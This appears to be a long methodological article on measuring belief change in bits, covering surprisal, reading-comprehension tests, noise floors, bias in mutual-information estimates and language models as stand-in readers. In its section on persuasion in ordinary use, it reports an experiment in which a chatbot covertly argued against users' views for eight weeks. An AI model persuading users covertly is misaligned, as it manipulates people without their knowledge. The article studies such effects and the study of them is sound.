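The surprisals of all the words in an article don't necessarily add up to its effect on the reader. A random string is a counterexample, like Itti and Baldi's television static. A string of ten characters, each equally likely to be any of 26 letters or ten digits, has a surprisal of about 52 bits. A resident who reads "k7xq2vz9wm" in the middle of the bridge article learns nothing about the bridge from it.

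Misspelled words also show that surprisal can differ from belief change, and they are easier to test. Suppose a resident has read "The council will close the Mill Street" and gives "bridge" a one-in-four chance of coming next, so that the word has a surprisal of 2 bits. When she reads it, her credence that the writer meant "bridge" rises from 25% to nearly 100%, a KL divergence of about 2 bits. Suppose instead that the article has "brigde", a slip the writer makes once in a thousand times. The probability of that spelling is one in 4,000, so its surprisal is about 12 bits. But the resident can tell what the writer meant, so her beliefs about the intended word still change by only about 2 bits.

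The misspelling "brigde" should take a reader far longer than "bridge" if effort depends on surprisal, but about the same time if effort depends on belief change. *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference* reports a test of these predictions by self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word while a computer times them. Reading times for misspelled words followed the size of the belief update, not the surprisal. A shorter account of the experiment, *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process* (Vigly, Qian and colleagues, 2025), argues that surprisal can systematically overestimate effort. The standard theory treats surprisal and belief change as equal because it assumes that the intended meaning completely determines the words on the page, which rules out errors such as misspellings.

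An older paper, *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019), reports that surprisal, calculated letter by letter, did predict how people read text containing errors, including how long their eyes stayed on a word and how often they skipped one. This result is compatible with the newer one despite the apparent conflict, because surprisal and belief change usually rise together and either can then predict reading time. The newer experiment is better evidence on which of them matters, since it tested a case where they did not rise together.

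Even the belief update in these experiments is about what the writer meant, not whether the bridge will close. Someone reading a novel can make thousands of such updates without changing any belief about the world. A long pause over a word suggests that the reader is working out what the sentence means, but she may still reject its claim.

### Questions before and after reading

The simplest way to check understanding is to ask questions about the text. *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, May 2026) defines a measure of this kind for science news. Readers answer six questions, read the text, and answer the same questions again without looking back. KnowledgeGain is the share of questions they get right afterwards minus the share they got right before.

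Four of the six questions ask about facts stated in the source. Two of these are true-or-false and two are multiple-choice. The last two questions are multiple-choice and ask for something the reader has to infer. Every question has an "I do not know" option, which is scored as wrong but recorded separately, so the researcher can distinguish a reader who filled a gap in their knowledge from one who corrected a false belief.

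To test the measure, Soós and colleagues recruited 30 science and engineering undergraduates and chose 30 research topics. For each topic they had a paper's abstract, a professional news article, and a tweet or thread promoting the work. They split the students into three groups and the topics into three blocks, then rotated the formats so that each student read ten texts in each format and each topic appeared in all three.

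| Format | Right before, % | Right after, % | Gain in points | Reading time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 21.7 | 80.3 | 58.6 | 168 |
| Abstract | 21.2 | 75.2 | 54.0 | 92 |
| Tweet or thread | 21.8 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 36 |

Students learned more from news articles and abstracts than from tweets, while the difference between news and abstracts could easily be chance. The tweets were at a disadvantage because the questions came from the abstracts, and a short post can't cover everything in an abstract. Tweets also took far less time to read. Per minute of reading, students gained 44 points from tweets, 35 from abstracts and 21 from news. The 58.6 points are a good estimate of how much someone learns from reading a news article for nearly three minutes, which is longer than many visitors to a news site will spend.

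The students had also seen the questions before they started reading, so they knew what to look for, unlike a resident who happens on the bridge article. The study had no group that answered twice without reading anything, so part of the gain could come from having a second try. This would affect all three formats alike, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

A second study compared articles from two AI generators, one of which had been tuned on texts that a simulated reader scored well. Participants who read the tuned generator's articles went from 42.4% to 88.1% correct, and those who read the other's went from 41.0% to 85.5%. The gains, 45.7 and 44.6 points, are too close to tell apart. The tuned generator did better on normalised gain, which divides each reader's gain by the most they could have gained (0.78 against 0.72), but the evidence for this difference is only moderate.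 When people chose between two articles on the same research, they preferred the tuned generator's in 87% of comparisons. A strong preference for one text is therefore weak evidence that people learn much more from it.

### Scoring understanding in bits

KnowledgeGain counts right answers, so a researcher can't convert it to bits directly. A class that gets 80% of the questions right isn't necessarily 80% sure of each answer. But if readers gave a probability for every option, the researcher could use the log score gain. The table shows four invented readers answering a question with four options.

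| Reader | Credence in the right answer | Choice before and after | KnowledgeGain | Log score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills a gap | 25% to 80% | "I do not know", then right | +1 | +1.68 |
| Corrects a false belief | 5% to 80% | wrong, then right | +1 | +4.00 |
| Becomes surer | 40% to 95% | right both times | 0 | +1.25 |
| Misreads the text | 25% to 5% | "I do not know", then wrong | 0 | −2.32 |

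KnowledgeGain gives the last two readers the same score, although one learned something and the other formed a false belief. Recording "I do not know" separately would reveal the misreading, but not that the third reader had become more confident in a lucky guess.

A reader who starts with equal credence in each possible answer can gain at most 10 bits from six questions, by becoming certain of every right answer. The two true-or-false questions can yield up to 1 bit each, and the four multiple-choice questions up to 2 bits each, assuming they have four options. The bits can be added up only if no answer gives away another. The total also depends on how many questions the researcher wrote, so it doesn't measure everything a reader learned from the text.

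### Understanding a claim without accepting it

A student who thought the research was nonsense could still get all six questions right, because the right answers are the ones in the abstract. This matters little for science news that nobody has reason to doubt, but a lot for persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* follows the political scientist John Zaller in treating receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps.

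A researcher studying the bridge article should therefore ask readers both whether the article says the bridge will close and how likely they think a closure is. If readers start at 50%, one who answers "yes" and "50%" has understood the article but given it no weight. One who answers "no" and "20%" may have missed a crucial word and believed her own misreading. If half of the readers misread the article this way and fall to 20% while the other half rise to 80%, the average log-odds shift is zero. Without the comprehension question, the researcher couldn't tell that readers trust the article and that it needs clearer wording.

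Researchers can also vary acceptance directly by changing what people know about the source. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain each talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The three groups differed only in the disclosures they saw. One group, for example, saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, and its server had no record of who was in which group, so it couldn't adapt. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive.

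The result must come from how people responded to the disclosure, since nothing else differed at the start. The most likely reason is that they trusted the arguments less. They may also have read the arguments less carefully, or replied in ways that led the chatbot to make weaker ones. A few questions about what the chatbot had argued would help distinguish these explanations.

### What is left after a month

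Most researchers measure persuasion as soon as the participant finishes reading or talking. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* says later follow-ups are rare, though it mentions one study that contacted people again 10 days and two months after they talked with GPT-4 about conspiracy theories.

The December 2025 studies included follow-ups. David Rand told the news agency AFP that after a month about a third of the effect remained in the United States and about half in Britain, according to Vanguard. For the American election experiment, that would leave about 1 point of the original 2.9-point gap. Hackenburg and colleagues report a lower figure for Britain, where 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. Their figure is safer to use because it comes from the analysis itself rather than from a rounded remark to a reporter.

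The fraction of a belief change that remains after a delay depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose the resident who went from 50% to 80% is back down to 60% a month later, and that nothing but the article has affected her belief. She has kept a third of the change in percentage points. In log-odds, she has kept 0.58 of 2 bits, or 29%. Her KL divergence from her starting belief has fallen from 0.28 bits to 0.03, so about a tenth remains. If the gap between the groups shrinks to a third, about a ninth of the mutual information remains.

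The control group has to answer again too. If the council announces the closure two weeks after the experiment, everyone's credence in both groups may go to 95%. The difference between the groups would then be zero even if no reader had forgotten the article. A reader can also forget the article but keep the belief she got from it, so asking what she remembers can't replace asking for her credence.

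Dropout is a bigger problem over a month than over ten minutes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 3,412 of 5,198 participants completed the follow-up survey five weeks later. The missing third may have remembered less, or cared less about the subject, than those who came back.

### Sending a text and reading it

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure, where participants read the text because the researcher pays them to. Outside a study, most people ignore most of what they receive. Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, considers getting someone's attention harder than being persuasive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter,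 including the cost of reaching people, costs between $48 and $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. The cost of reaching people limits how much a campaign saves by using AI.

Suppose the bridge article raises the share of readers who expect a closure from 50% to 60%. A researcher emails it to half of the town, and only one recipient in five reads it. The other four answer as they would have without it, so the two halves of the town differ by 2 percentage points instead of 10.

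Dilution may be much greater in political campaigns. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million text messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI system, or 1.2 per hundred messages. The share of people who replied would be higher if many of them received several messages. The last row of the table shows the result if 1.2% of people reply and each conversation has the same 10-point effect. All the figures are conversions that assume two groups of equal size.

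| Share who read or reply | Gap between groups | Log-odds shift, bits | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 0.58 | 0.0073 |
| 20% | 2 points | 0.12 | 0.0003 |
| 1.2% | 0.12 points | 0.007 | 0.000001 |

If only one person in five reads the article, the log-odds shift falls about fivefold and the mutual information about 25-fold. The researcher also needs about 25 times as many people to detect a gap of 2 points as reliably as a gap of 10 points.

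Unlike mutual information, the average of individual changes falls in proportion to the share of recipients who read the text. Suppose a fifth of recipients read it and go from 50% to 80%, while the rest stay at 50%. The average log-odds shift among all recipients is then 0.4 bits and the average KL divergence is 0.056 bits, each a fifth of the value for a single reader. A drop in mutual information from 0.0073 to 0.0003 bits therefore doesn't mean that the text became 25 times less persuasive to anyone.

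The 2 points are the effect of sending the article, and the 10 points are the effect of reading it. A newspaper deciding whether to email the article needs the 2 points. A researcher comparing how persuasively two AI systems write needs the 10. She can get from one to the other by dividing:

effect of reading = effect of sending / (share of recipients who read it − share of the control group who read it)

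Dividing the gap between the groups by the difference in the shares that read the article gives 2/(0.20 − 0) = 10 points. If recipients forwarded the article and 5% of the control group read it, the gap would shrink to 1.5 points, and 1.5/(0.20 − 0.05) would again give 10.

The formula assumes that the email has no effect on people who don't read the article. A subject line such as "Mill Street Bridge to close" could break this assumption by persuading people who never opened the message. Dividing by the share who opened it would then count the subject line's effect as part of the article's. The result also applies only to people who read such an email when they get one. They may drive across the bridge every day, and the article might have had less effect on neighbours who deleted the email, had they read it.

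Comparing recipients who read the article with those who didn't would be worse than using the formula. Recipients choose whether to read it, so the two groups probably held different beliefs to begin with. A good alternative is to send everyone an email with the same uninformative subject line, but give half of them the bridge article and the other half an article on gardening. People then decide whether to open the email before they know which article it contains, so the researcher can fairly compare those who opened it in each half.

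Often nobody knows how many people read a text, so the estimate of its persuasiveness depends on a guess at that number. Economists use a persuasion rate, which is the share of recipients who changed their answer because of a message, counting only those who wouldn't have given the new answer anyway. In the bridge example, half of the readers would have said "no" without the article, so a change of 10 percentage points is a persuasion rate of 20% (10 out of 50). *Blameocracy* (2025) uses this rate to measure how political rhetoric that assigns blame affects donations. The rate is 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached, and 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them.

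To estimate the effect of reading in bits, a researcher should divide the average change in percentage points by the share of recipients who read the text, and only then convert to bits. Suppose one recipient in five reads the text and goes from 50% to 90%, while the others stay at 50%. The average rises by 8 points to 58%. Dividing 8 points by one fifth gives the reader's 40-point change, which is a shift of 3.2 bits in log odds. Converting the average first gives 0.47 bits, and multiplying that by five gives only 2.3.

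### Persuasion in ordinary use

If AI is as persuasive as experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that they aren't, and that persuasiveness in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. The American midterm elections of November 2026 appear to fit this view. Campaigns and their supporters ran nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements and spent more than $187 million promoting them, mostly on the Republican side, but the Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* also reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

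The election result is weak evidence because there was no control group. Without the advertisements, the Republicans might have lost by more, and nobody could detect a shift of one or two points in a landslide. The finding about the Chinese accounts is more useful because it shows which step failed. Hardly any real voters saw the posts, so nobody can tell from this case whether the posts would have persuaded them.

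A field experiment gives much better evidence. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that stealthily argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

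Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If half of the comparison group gave the answer the chatbot argued for, the log-odds shifts are 0.06 and 1.29 bits. With groups of equal size, the mutual information between group and answer would be 0.00007 and 0.03 bits.

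Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to apply a laboratory figure to everyone who uses a chatbot. The figure can still be right for people who do have such a conversation, and the experiment found a large effect on them. The 35,000 conversations show that some voters will agree to argue with a campaign's AI system. Estimating the effect on voters as a whole therefore requires multiplying the laboratory effect by the share who agree, and adjusting for how much easier or harder they may be to persuade than paid participants.

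People in the stealth group encountered the arguments at various points over eight weeks and had time to forget some of them, while the open conversation came at the end. Forgetting could therefore explain part of the tenfold difference between the two effects.

Stealth persuasion could have had a near-zero effect for several reasons. If the policy came up for only one user in ten, an average effect of 1 point would mean about 10 points among those users, and a chatbot that raised the subject more often might persuade many more people. If the policy came up for nearly everyone, the stealthy arguments had little effect, and repeating them to more people would achieve little. Researchers could tell these cases apart using the chatbot's conversation logs, which record how often each user discussed the policy and what the chatbot replied.

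## Separating belief change from noise in the answers

In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of stealth persuasion produced 0.00007 bits of mutual information between a person's group and their answer. Two groups of 1,000 people would show about 0.0004 bits on average by chance, even if nobody had tried to persuade either group. Averaging the results of many repeated studies wouldn't remove these extra bits.

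Errors in a signed measure, such as a change in percentage points, fall both above and below the true value and tend to cancel. Mutual information and KL divergence can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, any error makes them too high. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* gives this explanation for the bias of estimates from limited data. Before a researcher can interpret a small result, she needs to know the measure's noise floor, which is the number of bits it gives when no beliefs have changed.

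### Small moves and random answers

When a reader's credence moves by a small amount d from a starting value p,

KL divergence ≈ d²/(2p(1 − p) ln 2)

where d is a fraction (0.05 for five points) and ln 2, about 0.693, converts the result to bits. The move is squared because a small rise in the credence for one answer comes with an equal fall in the credence for the other. The two terms of the KL formula then nearly cancel, and the remainder grows with the square of d. If the bridge article moves the resident from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 0.0025/0.347, or 0.007 bits.

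Suppose instead that she reads nothing and her belief stays at 50%, but her answers vary at random around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds fall between 40% and 60%. The variation in both answers adds to the difference between them, so the average of d² is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The average KL divergence is then 0.058 bits, eight times the effect of a real five-point shift. Even with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, noise alone would produce an average divergence as large as that effect.

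Noise affects the average signed log-odds shift much less. On that scale, a move from 50% to 55% is 0.29 bits, while the same noise gives individual shifts a standard deviation of about 0.85 bits. But errors in both directions are equally common, so they mostly cancel, and the average over 1,000 readers is typically off by only 0.03 bits.

This works less well when beliefs move towards 0% or 100%. The table assumes that everyone starts at 50% and that each answer is equally likely to be nine points too high or nine points too low.

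| True credence after reading | True KL divergence | Average measured | True log-odds shift | Average measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 3.17 | 4.36 |

If a reader's belief is 90%, an error of nine points upwards gives 99% and adds 3.5 bits to the log-odds, while the same error downwards gives 81% and subtracts only 1.1 bits. If the two errors are equally likely, they cancel in percentage points but not in log-odds, so the average measured shift is more than one bit too large.

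If a belief near 90% doesn't change, the signed shift still averages to zero as long as both answers vary equally. But the second answers may vary less, perhaps because people have had time to think. If the first answers are nine points too high or too low equally often and the second are exact, the log-odds appear to fall by 1.2 bits on average. A control group would reveal this if its second answers also became steadier.

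### Why people answer differently the second time

In Wolff and Folli's model of noise, a person has a range of possible credences, some more likely to come to mind than others. Whenever she needs a number, she draws one from this range and treats it as her belief. If she is asked again a minute later, she draws again. This differs from another natural explanation for noise, which is that people have a definite credence and report it carelessly.

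Wolff and Folli tested the model by asking 58 people for the same probabilities twice in each of six rounds of the box game, seven seconds apart and with no new information in between. Forty-three of them changed their minds in at least two rounds about which box was least likely. Both answers could earn money, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation. However, the instructions said the researchers were interested in whether estimates change over time, and Wolff and Folli acknowledge that this may have encouraged some people to change theirs.

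Before answering, participants saw how either 9 or 354 earlier players had chosen, and this also affected how often their two answers matched. Seeing 354 players' choices rather than 9 made a match about 8 percentage points more likely when those choices agreed with the participant's stated belief. It made a match about 17 points less likely when they disagreed, though the evidence for that figure is borderline. A text that contradicts its readers' beliefs may therefore make their answers noisier as well as shifting them.

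On this model, the spread of a person's answers partly reflects her beliefs. If an engineer's report confirms a resident's estimate, her repeated answers might move closer together. Asking her repeatedly could therefore detect that her belief has become firmer, which none of the five measures records.

Political scientists have studied the same problem with questions about preferences. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-choice question twice in one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer the second time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. The 23% figure is close to the midpoint of the 11% to 33% range they calculated for an American panel study from 1948.

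Jenke and King corrected known faults in the wording of four questions from a major election survey, but this hardly changed how consistently people answered. Consistency fell slightly on two questions and rose slightly on the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Jenke and King attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in people themselves.

The 23% can be turned into mutual information, but not into a standard deviation in points, because people made choices rather than reporting credences. If people split evenly between the two options and switch equally often in both directions, a person's first answer gives only 0.22 bits of information about her second, out of a possible 1 bit.

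### Measuring the noise floor

A researcher can measure the floor for KL divergence by asking the control group for its credences twice, with the article on gardening in between, and computing the average KL divergence between each member's two answers. Many experiments already collect these data, so researchers need only report the result.

Jenke and King list three conditions for interpreting such repeats: nothing relevant happens between the two questions, people don't remember their first answer, and those who drop out are neither more nor less consistent than those who stay. A long gap helps people forget but gives them time to hear news. Asking both questions in one survey, with others in between, avoids most dropout and news. Remembering the first answer is less of a problem than one might expect. In an earlier study that Jenke and King describe, none of the 9,472 people who answered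 a repeated question mentioned the repetition. A distinctive number on a slider may be easier to remember than a choice between two options, and people who repeat a number from memory make the noise floor look too low.

For small moves near 50%, the researcher can subtract the floor from the readers' average KL divergence. A reader's measured change is her true change c plus a random error e, and its square is c² + 2ce + e². If errors are equally likely in both directions, whatever the true change, the middle term averages to zero. The e² term is the floor, which the researcher measures in the control group. In the table above, subtracting 0.047 from 0.077 gives 0.030 bits, close to the true 0.029. For the readers who moved to 90%, the result is about 0.05 bits too high, because an error of the same number of percentage points adds more to the KL divergence there.

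Subtraction failed for the radio announcement because the control group's beliefs had actually changed, in the same direction as the readers', so the middle term didn't average to zero. Subtraction also fails if the article makes readers' answers less consistent, because the control group's floor then underestimates the noise in those answers.

If each reader answers twice before reading and twice afterwards, the researcher can estimate the noise from those answers. She calculates one change from the first answer of each pair and another from the second, then multiplies the two changes. If the errors are independent, they cancel out in the average of this product, leaving the average squared true change. For a true shift of five percentage points, the product averages 0.0025, which the small-move formula converts to 0.007 bits. However, readers must answer the same question four times, and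 the method fails if they repeat an earlier answer from memory, because the same error then appears in both changes.

A statistical model can estimate the noise in a whole sample's answers even if only some people answer the questions twice. In *Household Stock Market Beliefs and Learning*, Kézdi and Willis (2011) studied how likely Americans aged 55 to 64 thought share prices were to rise within a year, and to rise by at least 10%. Some people answered both questions again about half an hour later. Their model assumes that each person expects some average return and some amount of risk, which together imply an exact answer to each question. It also assumes that reported answers differ from the exact ones because of rounding, inattention and lack of effort. The repeated answers show how large these errors are, and so how much of the variation in answers reflects real disagreement.

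Kézdi and Willis used a model to separate noise from differences between people. A study of persuasion would have to add a term for the change that the text causes. Such a model uses the data efficiently, but its results depend on its assumptions. Kézdi and Willis, for example, assumed that everyone expects returns to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A researcher should therefore also publish the simpler figure with the floor subtracted.

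### Chance differences between the groups

Measured mutual information between group and answer is usually above zero even if the text has no effect and everyone answers with perfect consistency. Suppose 1,000 people are divided equally between an article that has no effect and a control text, and that half of all people would say "yes" whatever they read. By chance, one group will usually contain slightly more of the people who say "yes". The typical gap is about 3 percentage points, which gives 0.0007 bits.

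The general formula follows from a bias in estimates of entropy. Small samples look more lopsided, on average, than the process that produced them, so the estimates are too low. For example, two tosses of a fair coin give the same result half the time, and the observed shares then give an entropy of zero. The other half of the time, they give one head and one tail, and the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

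Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that with N observations in m categories the average shortfall is about (m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, if N is much larger than m. Mutual information equals the entropy of the groups plus the entropy of the answers, minus the entropy of the two together. The table of both together has the most cells and therefore the largest shortfall, and since its entropy is subtracted, the mutual information comes out too high. For a table with r rows and c columns, the excess is about

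(r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

Even if an article changes no one's beliefs, chance differences between two groups totalling 1,000 people produce an average estimate of 0.0007 bits for a yes-or-no question. For a slider from 0 to 100, the estimate is 100 times as large, 0.07 bits. A successful campaign that shifts yes-or-no answers by 10 points has an effect of 0.007 bits, so a researcher who entered slider answers directly into the formula could report ten times that effect for an article that did nothing.

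Real slider answers cluster at round numbers, so the bias is usually smaller than 0.07 bits. If everybody chose a multiple of ten, only 11 columns would contain answers, and the bias would be 0.007 bits. The bias can also be downward, as Paninski points out. When the answers separate the two groups perfectly, as in the example of 50% and 51%, the estimate equals the entropy of the group sizes, which is slightly less than the true 1 bit whenever coin tosses have made the groups unequal.

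Unlike KL divergence, the true mutual information falls when people answer inconsistently. Suppose an article raises the share of people whose settled answer is "yes" from 50% to 60%, but people give the opposite of their settled answer at random, often enough that 23% would change their answer if asked again. The gap in the recorded answers shrinks from 10 points to 7.3, and the mutual information falls from 0.0073 bits to 0.0039. Correcting for sample size doesn't reverse this loss, because a larger sample would also show a gap of 7.3 points.

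### Corrections and their costs

Using fewer categories is the simplest remedy. Ten equal bins reduce the bias for 1,000 people from 0.07 bits to 0.0065, and a yes-or-no split reduces it to 0.0007. Merging categories loses detail, however, and can never add information, as DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) explain in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*. The researcher should also choose the bins in advance, because trying several sets of bins and keeping the one that best separates the groups would bring the bias back.

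The Miller–Madow correction calculates the expected bias from the number of categories in use and subtracts it. If a study of 1,000 people with yes-or-no answers finds 0.0080 bits, the corrected estimate is 0.0073. The correction is easy to compute, but it removes only the average bias. For the full slider, the estimate still varies by about 0.01 bits from one sample to the next, so an effect of 0.007 bits would be undetectable even after a perfect correction. The method also fails when there are as many categories as people. Paninski found that with very few observations per category, it restores only 0.72 bits of the missing entropy, however much is missing.

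The researcher can estimate the bias by shuffling the group labels. She keeps everyone's answers, reassigns the labels at random, recomputes the mutual information, and repeats this a few thousand times. Since the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the answers, the average result is an estimate of the bias. She can also see how often chance alone produces a value as large as the observed one. The shuffle has to follow the original design. If she assigned whole towns to read the article, she must shuffle the labels across towns rather than individual residents, or the estimated bias will be too low.

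Another method extrapolates from how the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the true value is 0.007 bits and 1,000 people choose among 11 answers. The estimate is on average about 0.014 bits for the full sample, 0.022 for random halves, and 0.036 for random quarters. A curve through these points, extended to an infinitely large sample, ends near 0.007.

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, compared shuffling with this kind of extrapolation on simulated nerve cells, where they knew the true values. Both removed most of the bias when the sample was large enough. The small errors that remained mostly made the extrapolated estimate slightly too high and the shuffled estimate too low. Shuffling tends to overcorrect because it also destroys the real effect, and the bias is larger when there is no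 effect. Reporting both estimates therefore gives a rough range, and Lorenz and colleagues got the best results from a weighted combination of the two.

The bootstrap draws new samples from the people in the study, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recomputes the estimate each time. If the original estimate is 0.0080 bits and the resampled ones average 0.0087, the estimated bias is 0.0007 bits, and subtracting it from the original estimate gives 0.0073. The spread of the resampled estimates also gives an error range.

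DeDeo and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the mutual information between violence in two neighbouring Afghan provinces in 2007, with four levels of severity for each day. The corrected estimate was 0.04 ± 0.02 bits. For 365 days and a four-by-four table, the formula above gives a bias of about 0.018 bits, nearly half the corrected estimate.

Corrected estimates can fall below zero, although true mutual information can't. It's better to report negative estimates unchanged, because replacing them with zero would push the average over several studies upwards again.

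DeDeo and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap can't correct the KL divergence between two groups' answers, because the divergence becomes infinite if one group gives an answer that the other never gives. They recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each group with a mixture of both and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. It equals the mutual information between group and answer.

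Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the answers, can mislead. Paninski found that they are much too narrow and usually miss the true value when both the number of categories and the sample are large. Resampling also creates duplicate answers, which look like fine structure in methods that treat answers as continuous and use each person's nearest neighbours. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (2022) repeats an example with 200 pairs of correlated numbers, in which one such method overestimated the mutual information by a factor of four after resampling.

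None of these corrections can be exact for every possible set of beliefs. Paninski proves that every estimator of entropy or mutual information is biased in some cases. The average of any estimator is a polynomial in the true probabilities, but entropy is not a polynomial because it contains logarithms.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers who have never computed a bit may already have tested mutual information. The likelihood-ratio test, or G test, is a standard check of whether two groups differ in how often they give each answer, and its statistic is

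G = 2N ln 2 × mutual information in bits

where the mutual information is the uncorrected estimate. If the text has no effect, G averages (r − 1)(c − 1), which is the bias formula in other units. For two groups and a yes-or-no answer, G exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time by chance, so with 1,000 people any result below 0.0028 bits is compatible with no effect at the usual standard.

The same link implies that a study with yes-or-no answers needs about 5.7/I people to have an 80% chance of passing the test, where I is the true mutual information in bits. The table assumes two groups of equal size, with half of the control group saying "yes".

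| Gap between groups | Mutual information, bits | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.0073 | 780 |
| 2 points | 0.0003 | 19,600 |
| 1 point | 0.00007 | 78,500 |
| 0.12 points | 0.000001 | 5.4 million |

The 10-point effect shrank to the 2-point gap when only one in five recipients read the email. The last row corresponds to the campaign texts that 1.2% of people answered. At each of these sample sizes, chance inflates the estimate by about an eighth of the true value on average, so even a study large enough to detect an effect should correct for this.

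A finer answer scale makes the test harder to pass unless it also captures more of the effect. If slider answers carried the same 0.0073 bits as yes-or-no answers but were spread over 101 columns, the study would need about 4,000 people instead of 780.

The choice of measure matters even more for individual credences. Suppose an article moves readers from 50% to 55% and each answer varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher comparing the average signed log-odds shift with a control group's would need fewer than 300 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing the average KL divergence would take more than 4,000, because noise adds much more to the KL divergence than the article does. KL divergence is worth the larger sample only if the researcher expects readers to move in opposite directions.

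### When the true figure is large

Large amounts of mutual information are hard to estimate for a different reason. Suppose a researcher gives readers many different articles, asks them to write down what they learned, and measures how many bits of information each reply contains about its article. The answer could be dozens of bits. But if 1,000 people write 1,000 different replies, she can't tell whether they were choosing from a million equally likely replies or a billion, because even with a million there would be no repeats about 60% of the time.

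McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on methods that estimate a lower bound on mutual information from N observations. If the bound is correct 99% of the time, however the data are distributed, it can hardly ever exceed about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. For 1,000 people this is 27 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion people.

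The limit applies only to guarantees that make no assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos suggest an estimator that can give realistic large values, but without a guarantee. Most persuasion experiments are far below the limit because they compare two groups, and the mutual information between a reader's group and any answer is then at most 1 bit.

### What to report beside a figure in bits

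- The number of people in each group and the number of answer categories. Paninski asks for both because readers can't judge the bias without them.
- The noise floor from people who answered twice without reading the text, and the time between their answers.
- The estimate before and after correction, and the method of correction, with negative values left as they are.
- An interval for the effect, and how often shuffled labels gave a result at least as large.
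- The average change in percentage points and the signed log-odds shift, with the treatment of answers near 0% and 100%.

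## Using a language model in place of a human reader

Detecting a small effect can take thousands of human readers, and using a language model costs much less. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the researcher can ask it whether the Mill Street Bridge will close next year and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". She can then put the bridge article in front of the question and read the probabilities again.

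This also avoids several problems with human readers. The model has no memory of the first run, so the first answer can't influence the second. She can run the same model with and without the article, which gives her the pair of answers that nobody can observe in one person. The probabilities are the same each time, apart from tiny computational differences, so the noise floor is close to zero.

However, these bits measure a change in the model's answers, which is useful to know if residents ask a chatbot about the bridge and it looks up the article before replying. To predict how much the article would change the residents' own beliefs, a researcher also needs evidence that the model responds to texts as they do.

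### The persuasion score and the susceptibility score

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du et al., 2024) defines a text's persuasion score as the KL divergence between a model's answer probabilities with the text and without it. The paper uses natural logarithms, so the score is in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits. If the bridge article raises the model's probability of "yes" from 50% to 80%, its persuasion score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

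A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many texts, which equals the mutual information between the text and the answer. If half of the texts about the bridge move the model's probability to 80% and the other half move it to 20%, the susceptibility score is 0.28 bits.

The average persuasion score equals the mutual information only if the starting point is the model's average answer over all the texts, which is 50% here, as the paper's formula assumes. But a language model doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule, so its answer before reading any text might be 60%. The average score would then be 0.31 bits if that answer were the starting point, so a report should state which starting point it used.

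Du and colleagues tested the scores on six sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They took 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages, from a database of facts. For each topic they collected 50 real and 50 invented names and built 600 short texts, for example "The capital of Slovenia is Oz."

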